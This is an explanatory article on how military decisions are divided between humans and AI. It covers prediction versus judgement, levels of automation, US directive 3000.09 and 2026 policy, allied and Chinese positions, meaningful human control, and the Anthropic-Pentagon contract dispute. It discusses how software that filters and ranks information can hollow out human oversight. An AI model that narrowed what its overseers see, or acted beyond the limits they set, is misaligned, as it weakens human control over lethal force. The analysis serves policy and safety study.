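# Allocating judgement between humans and AI in military decision-making

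## The parts of a military decision and the ways to divide them

In military decision-making, commanders and their staffs work out what is happening, choose what to do about it and give orders. Armed forces have handed parts of that process to machines for decades, and they now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets and draft plans. People disagree about which parts should stay with humans, and much of the evidence comes from games and laboratories, where conditions differ a good deal from those of war.

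### An unidentified aircraft

An officer commands a battery of surface-to-air missiles that protects a town and an airfield. A new track appears on radar. The aircraft is flying towards the town and will be close enough to bomb it in about two minutes. It has not answered the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It may be an enemy bomber, a friendly jet with a broken transponder, or an airliner off its route. The officer can fire, hold fire or try to learn more, but learning more uses up the two minutes.

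Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision of this kind into data, prediction, judgement and action. The data are the radar returns, the aircraft's height and speed, the lack of a reply and the flight plans on file. Prediction means using data to fill in missing information, which need not be about the future. Here the missing information is whose aircraft this is, and a prediction might put the chance that it is hostile at 30%. Judgement means deciding what outcomes are worth, and so what to do with the prediction. The action is the launch or the order to hold fire.

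Military writers often describe the same process as the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. Goldfarb and Lindsay match data with observing, prediction with orienting, and judgement with deciding. The process is a loop because every action produces new data. If the officer asks for a fighter to take a look, the pilot's report becomes data for the next round. Goldfarb and Lindsay concede that in a real organisation the steps run in parallel and feed back into each other, so the scheme distinguishes the functions but does not fix their order.

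Some arithmetic shows what judgement contributes. A payoff is the value or cost of an outcome. Let *M* be the cost of letting a hostile bomber through, *F* the cost of shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft, and *p* the probability that the aircraft is hostile. Holding fire has an expected cost of *pM*, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Firing is therefore the cheaper choice when

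*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose the officer counts a wrongful shot as four times as bad as a missed bomber. The threshold is then 80%, and at 30% the battery holds fire. If the aircraft might carry a nuclear weapon, the officer might instead count a miss as nine times as bad as a wrongful shot. The threshold then drops to 10%, and the battery fires at the same 30%. A better radar would push *p* closer to 0 or 1 and so make the choice easier, but no radar can supply *F* and *M*. These numbers are invented, and officers with two minutes to decide do not calculate like this. Still, any rule about when to fire depends on somebody's weighing of the two errors, whether or not that person wrote it down.

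That person is often not the officer. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat setting objectives and limits, including the rules of engagement, as the central act of judgement in command. If a commander can define in advance exactly which conditions call for which action, a machine can apply that one judgement to a great many cases. Somebody has to make a new judgement each time when cases vary too much for that.

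### Two senses of judgement

Soldiers who praise a commander's judgement usually mean something broader than the setting of payoffs. They mean discernment, such as reading a confused situation, suspecting that an attack is a feint, or sensing that the standard procedure does not fit. Goldfarb and Lindsay take their epigraph from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who held that talent and genius operate outside the rules. They define judgement as setting payoffs, but they also want junior leaders to have some of that genius. Diplomats seem to use the broad sense too. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

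Judgement in the narrow sense stays with people almost by definition, because a machine that ranks outcomes must get its ranking from somewhere. That doesn't establish that discernment must also stay with people. Discernment mixes payoffs (is the town worth the risk?) with a good deal of prediction (is this a feint?), and whether software can match a commander at prediction is an empirical question whose answer may change from one year to the next.

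### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

The battery's software might be a decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and engages targets without further human action once it is activated. This definition is close to the US Defense Department's, which Hepworth and colleagues call the most commonly cited, though they add that none is universally accepted.

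The same equipment can fall on either side of the line. The American Patriot missile system has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic one. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes switching to the automatic mode when a ballistic missile approaches as trading control to the computer. In both Gulf wars, crews used Patriot against such missiles in a fully automatic mode that an operator monitored.

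The usual shorthand for these arrangements is the loop. A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop can watch and stop it, and a human out of the loop does neither. The terms fit single functions better than whole machines. An Air & Space Forces Magazine article on planned uncrewed aircraft that would fly as teammates of crewed ones put humans "on the loop" while the aircraft fly and manoeuvre by themselves. A flight lead or mission commander would still have to consent to any use of weapons, which puts the same human in the loop for that function.

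A human in the loop can also have less control than the term suggests. Suppose the battery's software is tracking forty objects. It shows the officer six of them, puts the unidentified aircraft at the top, labels it "probably hostile" and recommends a shot. The officer approves. This meets the definition of a human in the loop, and the officer could have refused. But the software chose and ranked the six objects, and it left out the other thirty-four, along with a partial match to a civilian flight plan that fell below its cut-off. The officer can reject the software's recommendations but can't use that veto to catch a threat it doesn't display, and two minutes leave little time to check the label against anything else.

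The same holds across the targeting cycle (also called the kill chain), the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. An analyst who approves every strike on a list may not have seen the candidates that scored too low to be included. Even software that recommends nothing has some influence. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a system that merges sensor feeds into one picture for commanders, though they fairly point out that any information a person assesses could influence a decision. Human staff also leave things out, so filtering is not in itself an objection to software. It matters more whether the officer knows what the filter removes and has a second source to check against.

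### Schemes for dividing the work

Engineers who study how people work with machines call this problem function allocation, and their first formal answer dates from 1951. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his co-workers, who were studying air traffic control, listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at detecting and perceiving things, improvising, and reasoning from particular cases to general rules. Machines were faster and more powerful, and better at routine work, deduction and doing several things at once. Hawley and colleagues summarise the resulting advice as giving each task to whichever does it better. In the battery, the computer would therefore calculate the track, and the officer would try to work out why a bomber is flying so slowly.

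Fitts's group qualified their list by noting that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. They also urged great caution about assuming that people can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down, a warning that later practice often ignored. By 1970, according to Hawley and colleagues, designers following another approach gave the machine everything it could do and left the operator whatever was too hard or too costly to automate. The remaining tasks may not make a job that anyone can do. Even motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An operator with a handful of unrelated tasks also has trouble understanding what the whole system is doing, which a sudden takeover requires.

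In 1963 a critic named Jordan argued that designers should start from the tasks people and machines perform together, not from a comparison of the two. Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, keeps a modern version of the list, with data, repetition and speed on the machine's side and context and aims on the human's, but one of his examples supports Jordan's point. A program for finding roadside bombs may be most useful if it finds only a few, provided they are the ones that soldiers miss. A more accurate program that spots the badly hidden bombs would add less to a human-machine team, meaning people and software that share a task and depend on each other's output. Ryseff is less persuasive when he writes that algorithms will never understand which adversaries should be defeated, because this is the kind of forecast about machines that Fitts's group sensibly hedged.

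A second scheme grades how much the computer does. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a scale of levels for remote-controlled undersea vehicles and manipulators, and this scale became the standard one. Hawley and colleagues give a later version by Sheridan, which is roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
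| 2 | Offers the full set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its program so determines |
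| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the operator |

The loop terms map fairly easily onto these levels. Up to level 5 the human is in the loop, at level 6 the human is on the loop, and from level 7 upwards the human is out of the loop and learns of each action too late to stop it, if at all. At level 6, the human's control depends heavily on the length of the veto period, such as whether there are ten seconds or ten minutes to veto a launch.

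But one number per system is too coarse for the officer's case, because the computer may do nearly all of one part of the job and almost none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages that can each be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the battery, the first stage is highly automated because the radar searches the sky unaided. The second is too, if the software classifies the track. The third is moderately automated, since the software recommends an action and the officer approves it. The fourth is highly automated because the missile guides itself once the officer has approved. A policy that covers only the third stage would count this as a human decision, even if the software did the analysis behind it.

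These stages resemble Goldfarb and Lindsay's four parts, except that choosing an action is not the same as judgement. A machine can choose an action using payoffs that people set months earlier, in which case they made the judgement long before the aircraft appeared.

Hawley and colleagues report that Parasuraman and colleagues would decide how far to automate each stage by looking at how reliable the automation is, what happens when it fails, and how it affects the operator's workload, awareness and skills. They would keep people active in the process even if that somewhat reduced theoretical performance. For the battery, this probably means more automation against ballistic missiles, where speed matters most, and less when many airliners are in the sky.

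*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, went further and recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy altogether. The task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of these levels and found the studies of little help to designers. It argued that Sheridan's ladder was a vocabulary for describing what people and computer are doing at a given moment, but the armed services had turned it into a roadmap, as though a good system should move to higher levels. A mission consists of many functions, some running at once and each with its own division of labour, so a system can be at several levels simultaneously. The roadmaps also drew attention away from the people working with the computer. The task force blamed them for brittle designs, whose gaps the services had to fill with extra staff.

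It proposed that designers ask instead who does which mental task, at which echelon of command and in which phase of the mission, and what each choice sacrifices. One such trade-off is between optimal performance and resilience. An algorithm is optimal only for situations that its designers understood, so a classifier that performs very well on familiar flight patterns may fail when the enemy tries a new one.

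The task force relied on expert review and did not compare versions of the same system built with and without levels. Its examples come mostly from uncrewed vehicles before 2012. Its criticism is more credible because it thought the department used too little automation. It objects to levels as a design target, but they are still a usable way to describe who does what at a given moment.

### Tactical, operational and strategic decisions

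The Defense Science Board's point about echelons matters because the officer's problem is at the tactical level, the lowest of the three conventional levels of war. Tactical decisions concern single engagements, and the time available to make them ranges from seconds to hours. Sensors supply plenty of data about the object on the screen but less about the intentions behind it. The political consequences are usually small.

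Operational decisions arrange forces and supplies across a campaign, over days or weeks. Staffs compare candidate plans for the commander, called courses of action, using data that are abundant but uneven. Software is well suited to some of this work. The task force gave the example of matching dozens of aircraft, each with several possible sensors and weapons, to dozens of targets, which staffs in 2012 still did largely by hand.

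At the strategic level, governments decide whether to fight, for what, and when to stop, often over weeks or months. They lack data because few past wars are similar enough to the present one for statistical learning. Ministers, allies and voters also disagree about the payoffs. Goldfarb and Lindsay contrast strategy and command with logistics, where records are plentiful and goals are settled. An experiment in which volunteers classify images with a computer's help is relevant to tactical predictions but provides very little evidence about war aims.

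The three features do not always occur together. Warning of a nuclear attack leaves only minutes for the gravest strategic decision, and Hawley and colleagues treat a computer that launches nuclear missiles without human consent as plainly unacceptable, regardless of what an analysis of relative skill might suggest. Small decisions can also have large effects. The American general Charles Krulak coined the phrase "the strategic corporal" for the junior soldier whose conduct on one street changes the politics of a war, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI that extends the reach of such soldiers to make their judgement matter more. The battery's officer is in the same position. If the aircraft is an airliner from a neutral country, *F* includes that country's response, which the officer has two minutes to estimate with only the rules of engagement as a guide.

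## What military rules and doctrine say about who decides

An officer's rules of engagement are the last in a long chain of official texts that includes treaties, ministry directives, doctrine manuals and statements to foreign governments. These texts are good evidence of how a government intends to divide decisions between people and machines, but poor evidence of what crews and staffs do. A rule that a person must approve each strike doesn't show how long that person looks at the screen, and governments write these texts partly for allies, voters and adversaries. The texts still matter in practice because they determine which weapons a military may buy and who is accountable for a mistake.

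### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The best known of these texts is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "judgment". "Judgment" probably has its broad sense here, since commanders and operators must also apply the law of war and the rules of engagement to whatever situation they face.

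The rule does not require a person to approve each shot. The directive expressly covers autonomous weapons, and people can exercise their judgement earlier, when they decide where, when and against what to switch the weapon on. The directive also requires the weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and to stop or ask the operator for more input if it can't. Testers must try it against an enemy who adapts. Operators must be able to understand the display, see the state of the system and switch functions off.

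Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target. In a semi-autonomous weapon, the software may find, track, identify and rank targets, and time the shot, as long as an operator chooses the individual target or a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a missile that searches for and attacks any tank of a given model would be autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

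Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment, not at people. A Patriot battery that automatically shoots down ballistic missiles aimed at its own airfield seems to qualify. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not require the department to publish its reviews, so outsiders can't easily tell how strict they are.

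The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The department adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. So both of the officer's possible errors count, missing a bomber and firing a wrongful shot. Whoever sets the rules for a particular weapon and operation decides how to weigh one against the other.

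The directive binds every part of the Defense Department and nobody else. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, and that the United States has no government-wide policy on such weapons. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines and several kinds of munition.

The last exclusion matters most for decision-support systems, because it exempts all "systems that are not weapon systems". A program that sorts intelligence and proposes targets to an analyst is not a weapon, so the rule about human judgement does not govern its design. If engineers built the same program into a missile battery, the battery would probably count as semi-autonomous as long as an operator still chose the targets, and so would not need the senior review.

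Some rules do apply to decision-support software. Under the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, staff are to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with any AI, and the law of war holds commanders responsible for their strikes. But beyond that responsibility, the law sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain a force may use AI, according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. The software that showed the officer six of forty objects therefore falls largely outside the best-known American rule on who decides.

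### American policy in 2026

In a January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. One of the strategy's main projects was to develop AI agents, programs that carry out multistep tasks, for everything from planning campaigns to executing the kill chain. That spring he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions", Lyngaas reports.

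Both statements can be true, because a person can approve strikes that agents have found, ranked and recommended. Hegseth's assurance covers only the approval, not the earlier steps.

A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That does not fairly describe the directive, which provides for weapons that need no approval after activation. It also does not fit the Patriot crews of the two Gulf wars, who were on the loop rather than in it.

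Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published in June, reports that the US armed forces approved a revised targeting manual in April without releasing it. The manual describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

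The same manual warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply any. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing. The passage about AI-initiated action appears in a chapter on the future of targeting, so it is evidence of what planners expect rather than of how any unit works now. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

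Directive 3000.09 is also due to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires it to review the text every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version.

The order's wording hints that the Pentagon may drop the older phrase about appropriate human judgement, but does not prove that it will. The order omits that phrase and asks for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It also asks for AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop would meet that standard. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, wrote only that the memorandum could signal a major change.

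The department also plans a new command to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reported that Hegseth announced the command on 30 September and did not expect it to exist for another year. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had set the first deadlines for building it.

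### British, NATO and Chinese positions

Britain's main policy, a 2022 paper called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry explained that this could mean supervising the system in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. The second option would allow a weapon to choose its own targets within a set time and area, much as the American directive does. Britain opposes weapons that have no such involvement at any point in their life cycle, but it has not promised that a person will approve every attack.

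British targeting doctrine usefully separates the question of whether a force could lawfully strike a target from the question of whether it should. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, a legal adviser considers the first question and a policy adviser considers the second. The article gives the example of an enemy commander whose location is known and whom the force could lawfully kill. He is about to move, but he is also in secret talks that might lead to a ceasefire. Predictions about the talks would help, but weighing the value of a ceasefire against the lives he may take requires judgement in the narrow sense.

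The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. Its principle on responsibility uses almost the same words as the American one, "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and adds that clear human responsibility must apply. The alliance does not list decisions that machines may or may not take, and members keep their own rules on weapons. Members share a philosophy of mission command, in which a commander states the aim and the acceptable risk and lets subordinates decide how to proceed. Hepworth and colleagues cite research that found considerable differences in how Western forces apply mission command, so a common doctrine is weak evidence that forces operate in the same way.

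China's public position sounds stricter but may restrict less in practice. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. An unacceptable weapon would be lethal, act without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would affect almost nothing, because few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off. Hepworth and colleagues call China's 2018 criteria technologically and logically implausible. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous as long as people could suspend them at any time.

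These papers were written for diplomats. Under them, humans keep the power to stop the machine, which corresponds to a human on the loop. The papers do not show what a Chinese missile crew is trained to do when it has two minutes to decide, and China publishes much less of its operational doctrine than the United States or Britain.

### Nuclear commitments and the UN talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than fifty states support it, though China and Russia do not. It is not legally binding. It covers military AI in general, including the decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to follow machine advice more than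 its accuracy warrants. The declaration is one of the few official texts that treat the approving human as a possible source of error.

The first version of the declaration also asked states to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment in 2022. The version that other states endorsed later in 2023 did not include the clause.

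In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, and it is about as clear as any of these texts, since a computer that launched nuclear weapons on its own would plainly breach it. But it is narrower than the American, British and French commitment, which also covers the steps that inform the decision. Under the Lima statement, software could classify a radar track as an incoming missile and show a president that six minutes remain, and the president would still have control over the decision. The statement also provides no way to check whether either side complies.

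Talks on conventional weapons have moved more slowly. A group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he describes as "morally repugnant", but the large military powers have preferred looser commitments.

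Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is. This disagreement matters in practice because a state can support a ban without giving up any weapon it plans to build, if the definition leaves those weapons out.

### Meaningful human control and meaningful human command

For years campaigners and many governments at the UN talks asked for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. A widely used account by the American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015) sets three conditions for such control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful. Designers must have tested the weapon, and trainers must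 have prepared the operators, well enough for that control to be effective.

The case for this standard is that it covers how well a decision is made as well as whether one is made. An officer who approves a label without time to check it would not meet the standard. The standard also keeps responsibility with someone who understood what was about to happen. Without such a person, there may be nobody a court could fairly punish for a wrongful strike.

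Hepworth and colleagues object that the standard assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. A soldier directing fifty drones over a poor radio link cannot supervise each one, and commanders do not control human subordinates that closely either. They prefer "meaningful human command". In the Australian doctrine they use, command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is the narrower task of ensuring that subordinates carry out orders. The commander would state the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable level of risk, and the machines would work within them.

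The Australian philosopher Kate Devitt proposed in 2023 that a commander could record decisions before an operation, when there is time to think and consult lawyers. The machine would then apply those decisions when events move too fast, or too slowly, for a person to stay attentive. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they later become unable to say so.

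Under a directive, the battery might fire automatically at ballistic missiles until dawn. It would fire at an aircraft only if the chance that the aircraft is hostile exceeds 80%, and never if the aircraft is within ten kilometres of a filed civilian route. The threshold would drop to 10% if headquarters warned of a nuclear attack. Writing such a directive may well be a better exercise of judgement than anything the officer could manage in two minutes. The directive makes the payoffs explicit, and investigators can read it afterwards.

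The proposal also depends on the commander having foreseen the case. An enemy who learns about the civilian exemption can fly a bomber along the airline route. A human subordinate might notice the bomber behaving oddly and realise that the commander would not want the exemption to apply. Mission command relies on this discernment, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" on whether machines can meet several of its principles. The proposal is therefore strongest where situations are few and well understood, as in missile defence, and weakest where the enemy has room to deceive.

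Critics say all of these phrases are too vague to test. When the Pentagon revised its directive in 2023, Human Rights Watch (2023) called the unchanged wording a missed opportunity, and the Arms Control Association noted that the department had again left "appropriate levels of human judgment" unexplained. The UN expert group's newer wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combines several disputed words. Two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the officer with six objects on the screen had meaningful control, and none of the texts would show which was right.

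American diplomats have defended the flexibility, arguing that the right amount of human judgement differs between a missile interceptor and a drone over a city, so a fixed rule would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. This is a fair point, since law has many flexible standards, such as "reasonable care", that work well enough. But those standards work because courts apply them case by case and publish the results, while weapons reviews are mostly secret. Without published cases, "appropriate" can easily come to mean whatever the military already does.

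A rule that outsiders could test would need measurable terms, such as a minimum time for each decision or the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Time is easier to estimate. The War on the Rocks article divides a day by a thousand strikes, the reported tempo of the American campaign against Iran, and gets about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. The real figure could be much longer, because this assumes one decision at a time and several teams can work in parallel. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

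### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tried to settle part of the division of judgement between humans and AI by contract. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. Hegseth replied that Anthropic must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. His January strategy had already ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" terms.

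Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. Bloomberg reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the company insisted that humans make the final decision to use force. A supplier knows its product's weaknesses better than most customers do. It also has some reason to want a written limit when the official standard is vague and the government can rewrite it in 90 days.

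The Pentagon argues that the authority to choose belongs to the president, who is elected and answers for the armed forces through a chain of command, and not to Anthropic's board, which voters did not elect. It also argues that a commander in the middle of an operation needs to know that the software will work and that no company can withdraw it over a disagreement about the mission. If every supplier added its own conditions, a staff using software from ten suppliers would have to follow ten sets of private rules.

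The limit that Anthropic wanted would not have restricted most of the targeting cycle. Claude was already helping to flag potential targets in the war with Iran, and the company said it objected to removing the human from the final decision. Its contract would have separated autonomous weapons from decision support in nearly the same way as Directive 3000.09. It would have done little about a person who approves a list that software has already filtered. A contract also binds only the company that signs it, and the Pentagon can buy from another supplier.

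After the talks failed, Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. By 1 October 2026 a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline that ran beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

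The June memorandum extends the government's position to the whole industry. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that personnel depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring read this as an order to drop AI firms that want to limit how the government uses their products. But the text refers to a repeated pattern of conduct and does not specifically mention usage limits, so a company that asked for one during negotiations might still be able to argue that the provision does not apply to it. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires them.

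## The theory that cheaper prediction makes human judgement more valuable

Governments justify keeping people in military decisions mostly on legal and moral grounds. Economics offers another reason to keep them, because what they contribute may become more valuable as the AI they use improves. Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) expands on this argument, which they first made in 2020. They think AI mainly complements soldiers and commanders, contrary to the common assumption that it will simply replace them.

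### From cheap prediction to scarce judgement

The argument is that machine learning has made prediction cheaper, so organisations make many more predictions and need more data and more human judgement about what the possible outcomes are worth. In the same way, when bread gets cheaper, people eat more of it and so buy more butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay give the example of a weather forecast in *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* (The National Interest). Software can predict rain, but a person must decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying an umbrella. If forecasts were expensive, people might buy one only before a harvest or a wedding, but with free forecasts they have to make the umbrella decision every morning.

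Under the rule for firing at the unidentified aircraft, *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*), two commanders can take opposite actions on the same prediction. Suppose the software estimates a 0.95 probability that the aircraft is hostile. One commander considers a wrongful shot nine times as bad as a missed bomber, so *F* = 9, *M* = 1, the threshold is 0.90, and the battery fires. Another commander, whose battery is under a busy airline route, considers a wrongful shot ninety-nine times as bad, so the threshold is 0.99 and the battery holds fire. Firing has an expected loss of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 for the first commander and 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 for the second, while holding fire has an expected loss of 0.95 for both.

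If a poorer radar meant that the software could never report a probability above 0.60, both commanders would hold fire, and their disagreement over whether a wrongful shot is nine or ninety-nine times as bad would make no difference. At 0.95, that disagreement determines whether the battery fires. At 0.999, both commanders would fire, and it would again make no difference. Improving a single prediction therefore raises the value of judgement only up to a point, though an enemy who disguises his aircraft will usually keep the battery well short of 0.999. Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim is also safer when applied to the total number of judgements, because a battery that once followed four tracks may now follow forty, and someone must decide what to do about each.

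Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, formally modelled the relationship between prediction and judgement. In their model, a person chooses between a safe action, whose payoff is the same in every state of the world, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state. They defined judgement as the effortful thought needed to work out the payoff in each state. They found that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult.

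That proviso is a problem for a theory of war. If a government can't decide whether a possible ceasefire is worth sparing an enemy commander, a better forecast of the ceasefire talks won't help it much. The officer at the battery also has no safe action, since holding fire may lead to the loss of a town. The model supports the general mechanism, but least in the hardest cases, where Goldfarb and Lindsay most expect people to remain important.

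They also argue from history. When industrial machinery took over much of the work of moving and firing, and digital sensors later took over much of the work of collecting data, labour moved to other parts of the decision instead of disappearing. Headquarters grew larger and their staffs better educated each time. This is evidence for the theory, but it comes from cases in which machines left interpretation and choice to people, so it can't show what will happen if machines take on those parts too.

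### Four kinds of military task

AI has done best in businesses that had plenty of data and knew what they wanted. A Georgia Tech release on the 2022 article gives the example of Rio Tinto, a mining company that moves material in self-driving trucks. The company has good maps and regular traffic, and people rarely need to step in unless something blocks a road. Armies seldom have such conditions. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) points out that AI companies can train their systems on many repetitions and operate under the rule of law, whereas wars are rare and nobody enforces the rules reliably.

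Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether data are plentiful or sparse and whether the judgement is well defined or difficult. Machines have the advantage when data are plentiful and the judgement is well defined, as in logistics and administration. Goldfarb and Lindsay suggest that AI can probably help with anything a bureaucracy already does well. People have the advantage when data are sparse and the judgement is difficult, as in strategy and command.

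If data are plentiful but the judgement is difficult, Goldfarb and Lindsay recommend human-machine teams, as in intelligence and planning. Surveillance produces more material than analysts can read, so software helps, but people have to notice when a change of mission has made the material irrelevant. If the judgement is well defined but data are sparse, automation is risky. A weapon with clear orders to destroy enemy vehicles may fire on civilians or friendly troops if it has poor data on which vehicles are the enemy's. Clear orders make the error worse because nothing in them causes the weapon to hold fire.

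The scheme is useful mainly because it sorts tasks by their conditions rather than by how important they seem. But a task can move from one category to another in a day. Fuel deliveries are routine until the enemy bombs the depots. Then the records are wrong, and somebody must decide which brigade goes without fuel. A force that automated its supply system in peacetime would then have one suited to conditions that no longer exist.

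A judgement can also be well defined and wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* lists the "body count" of the Vietnam War among its historical failures. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during much of the war, used the number of enemy dead to measure progress. Staffs could count the dead, compare the totals and try to increase them, but the totals gave little indication of whether the United States was achieving its political aims. Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme has no test for whether a definition is good, so a commander who adopted such a measure would seem to have moved the task from difficult judgement to defined judgement and made it fit for automation.

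The scheme's treatment of data is also somewhat dated. In 2020, a military AI system typically needed many examples of its specific task. Language models learn from general text and can attempt a task with few or no examples. This allows more tasks to be automated, but it doesn't make the answers reliable, and a fluent answer may hide how little information it was based on.

### Judgement in advance and judgement case by case

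Whether a commander can specify a judgement in advance also affects who holds power in an army. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect rules written at headquarters to shift authority towards senior commanders. They compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead to one standard treatment, so the developer of a diagnostic system could build in the treatment and leave the doctor little to do. Diabetes and depression have many possible treatments that depend on the patient, so a doctor must look at each prediction and choose.

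Armies face both kinds of case. Headquarters can write a rule for ballistic missiles, which follow known paths and carry no passengers. It can't write one for every crowd a patrol might meet, so a corporal has to look at the software's prediction, ask whether the data behind it are sound and decide what the mission requires. Goldfarb and Lindsay would also like the corporal to be a talented hacker who can reprogram the system when a new situation arises. They warn against underestimating how much this asks of a junior soldier.

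They expect that judgement in war will more often be spread among many people than concentrated in a few, and they don't think this will go smoothly. More people will be able to block a decision, and some will use that power to benefit their own service or faction. Senior politicians may also intervene in individual strikes. Shared responsibility may make it hard to hold anyone to account for the outcome.

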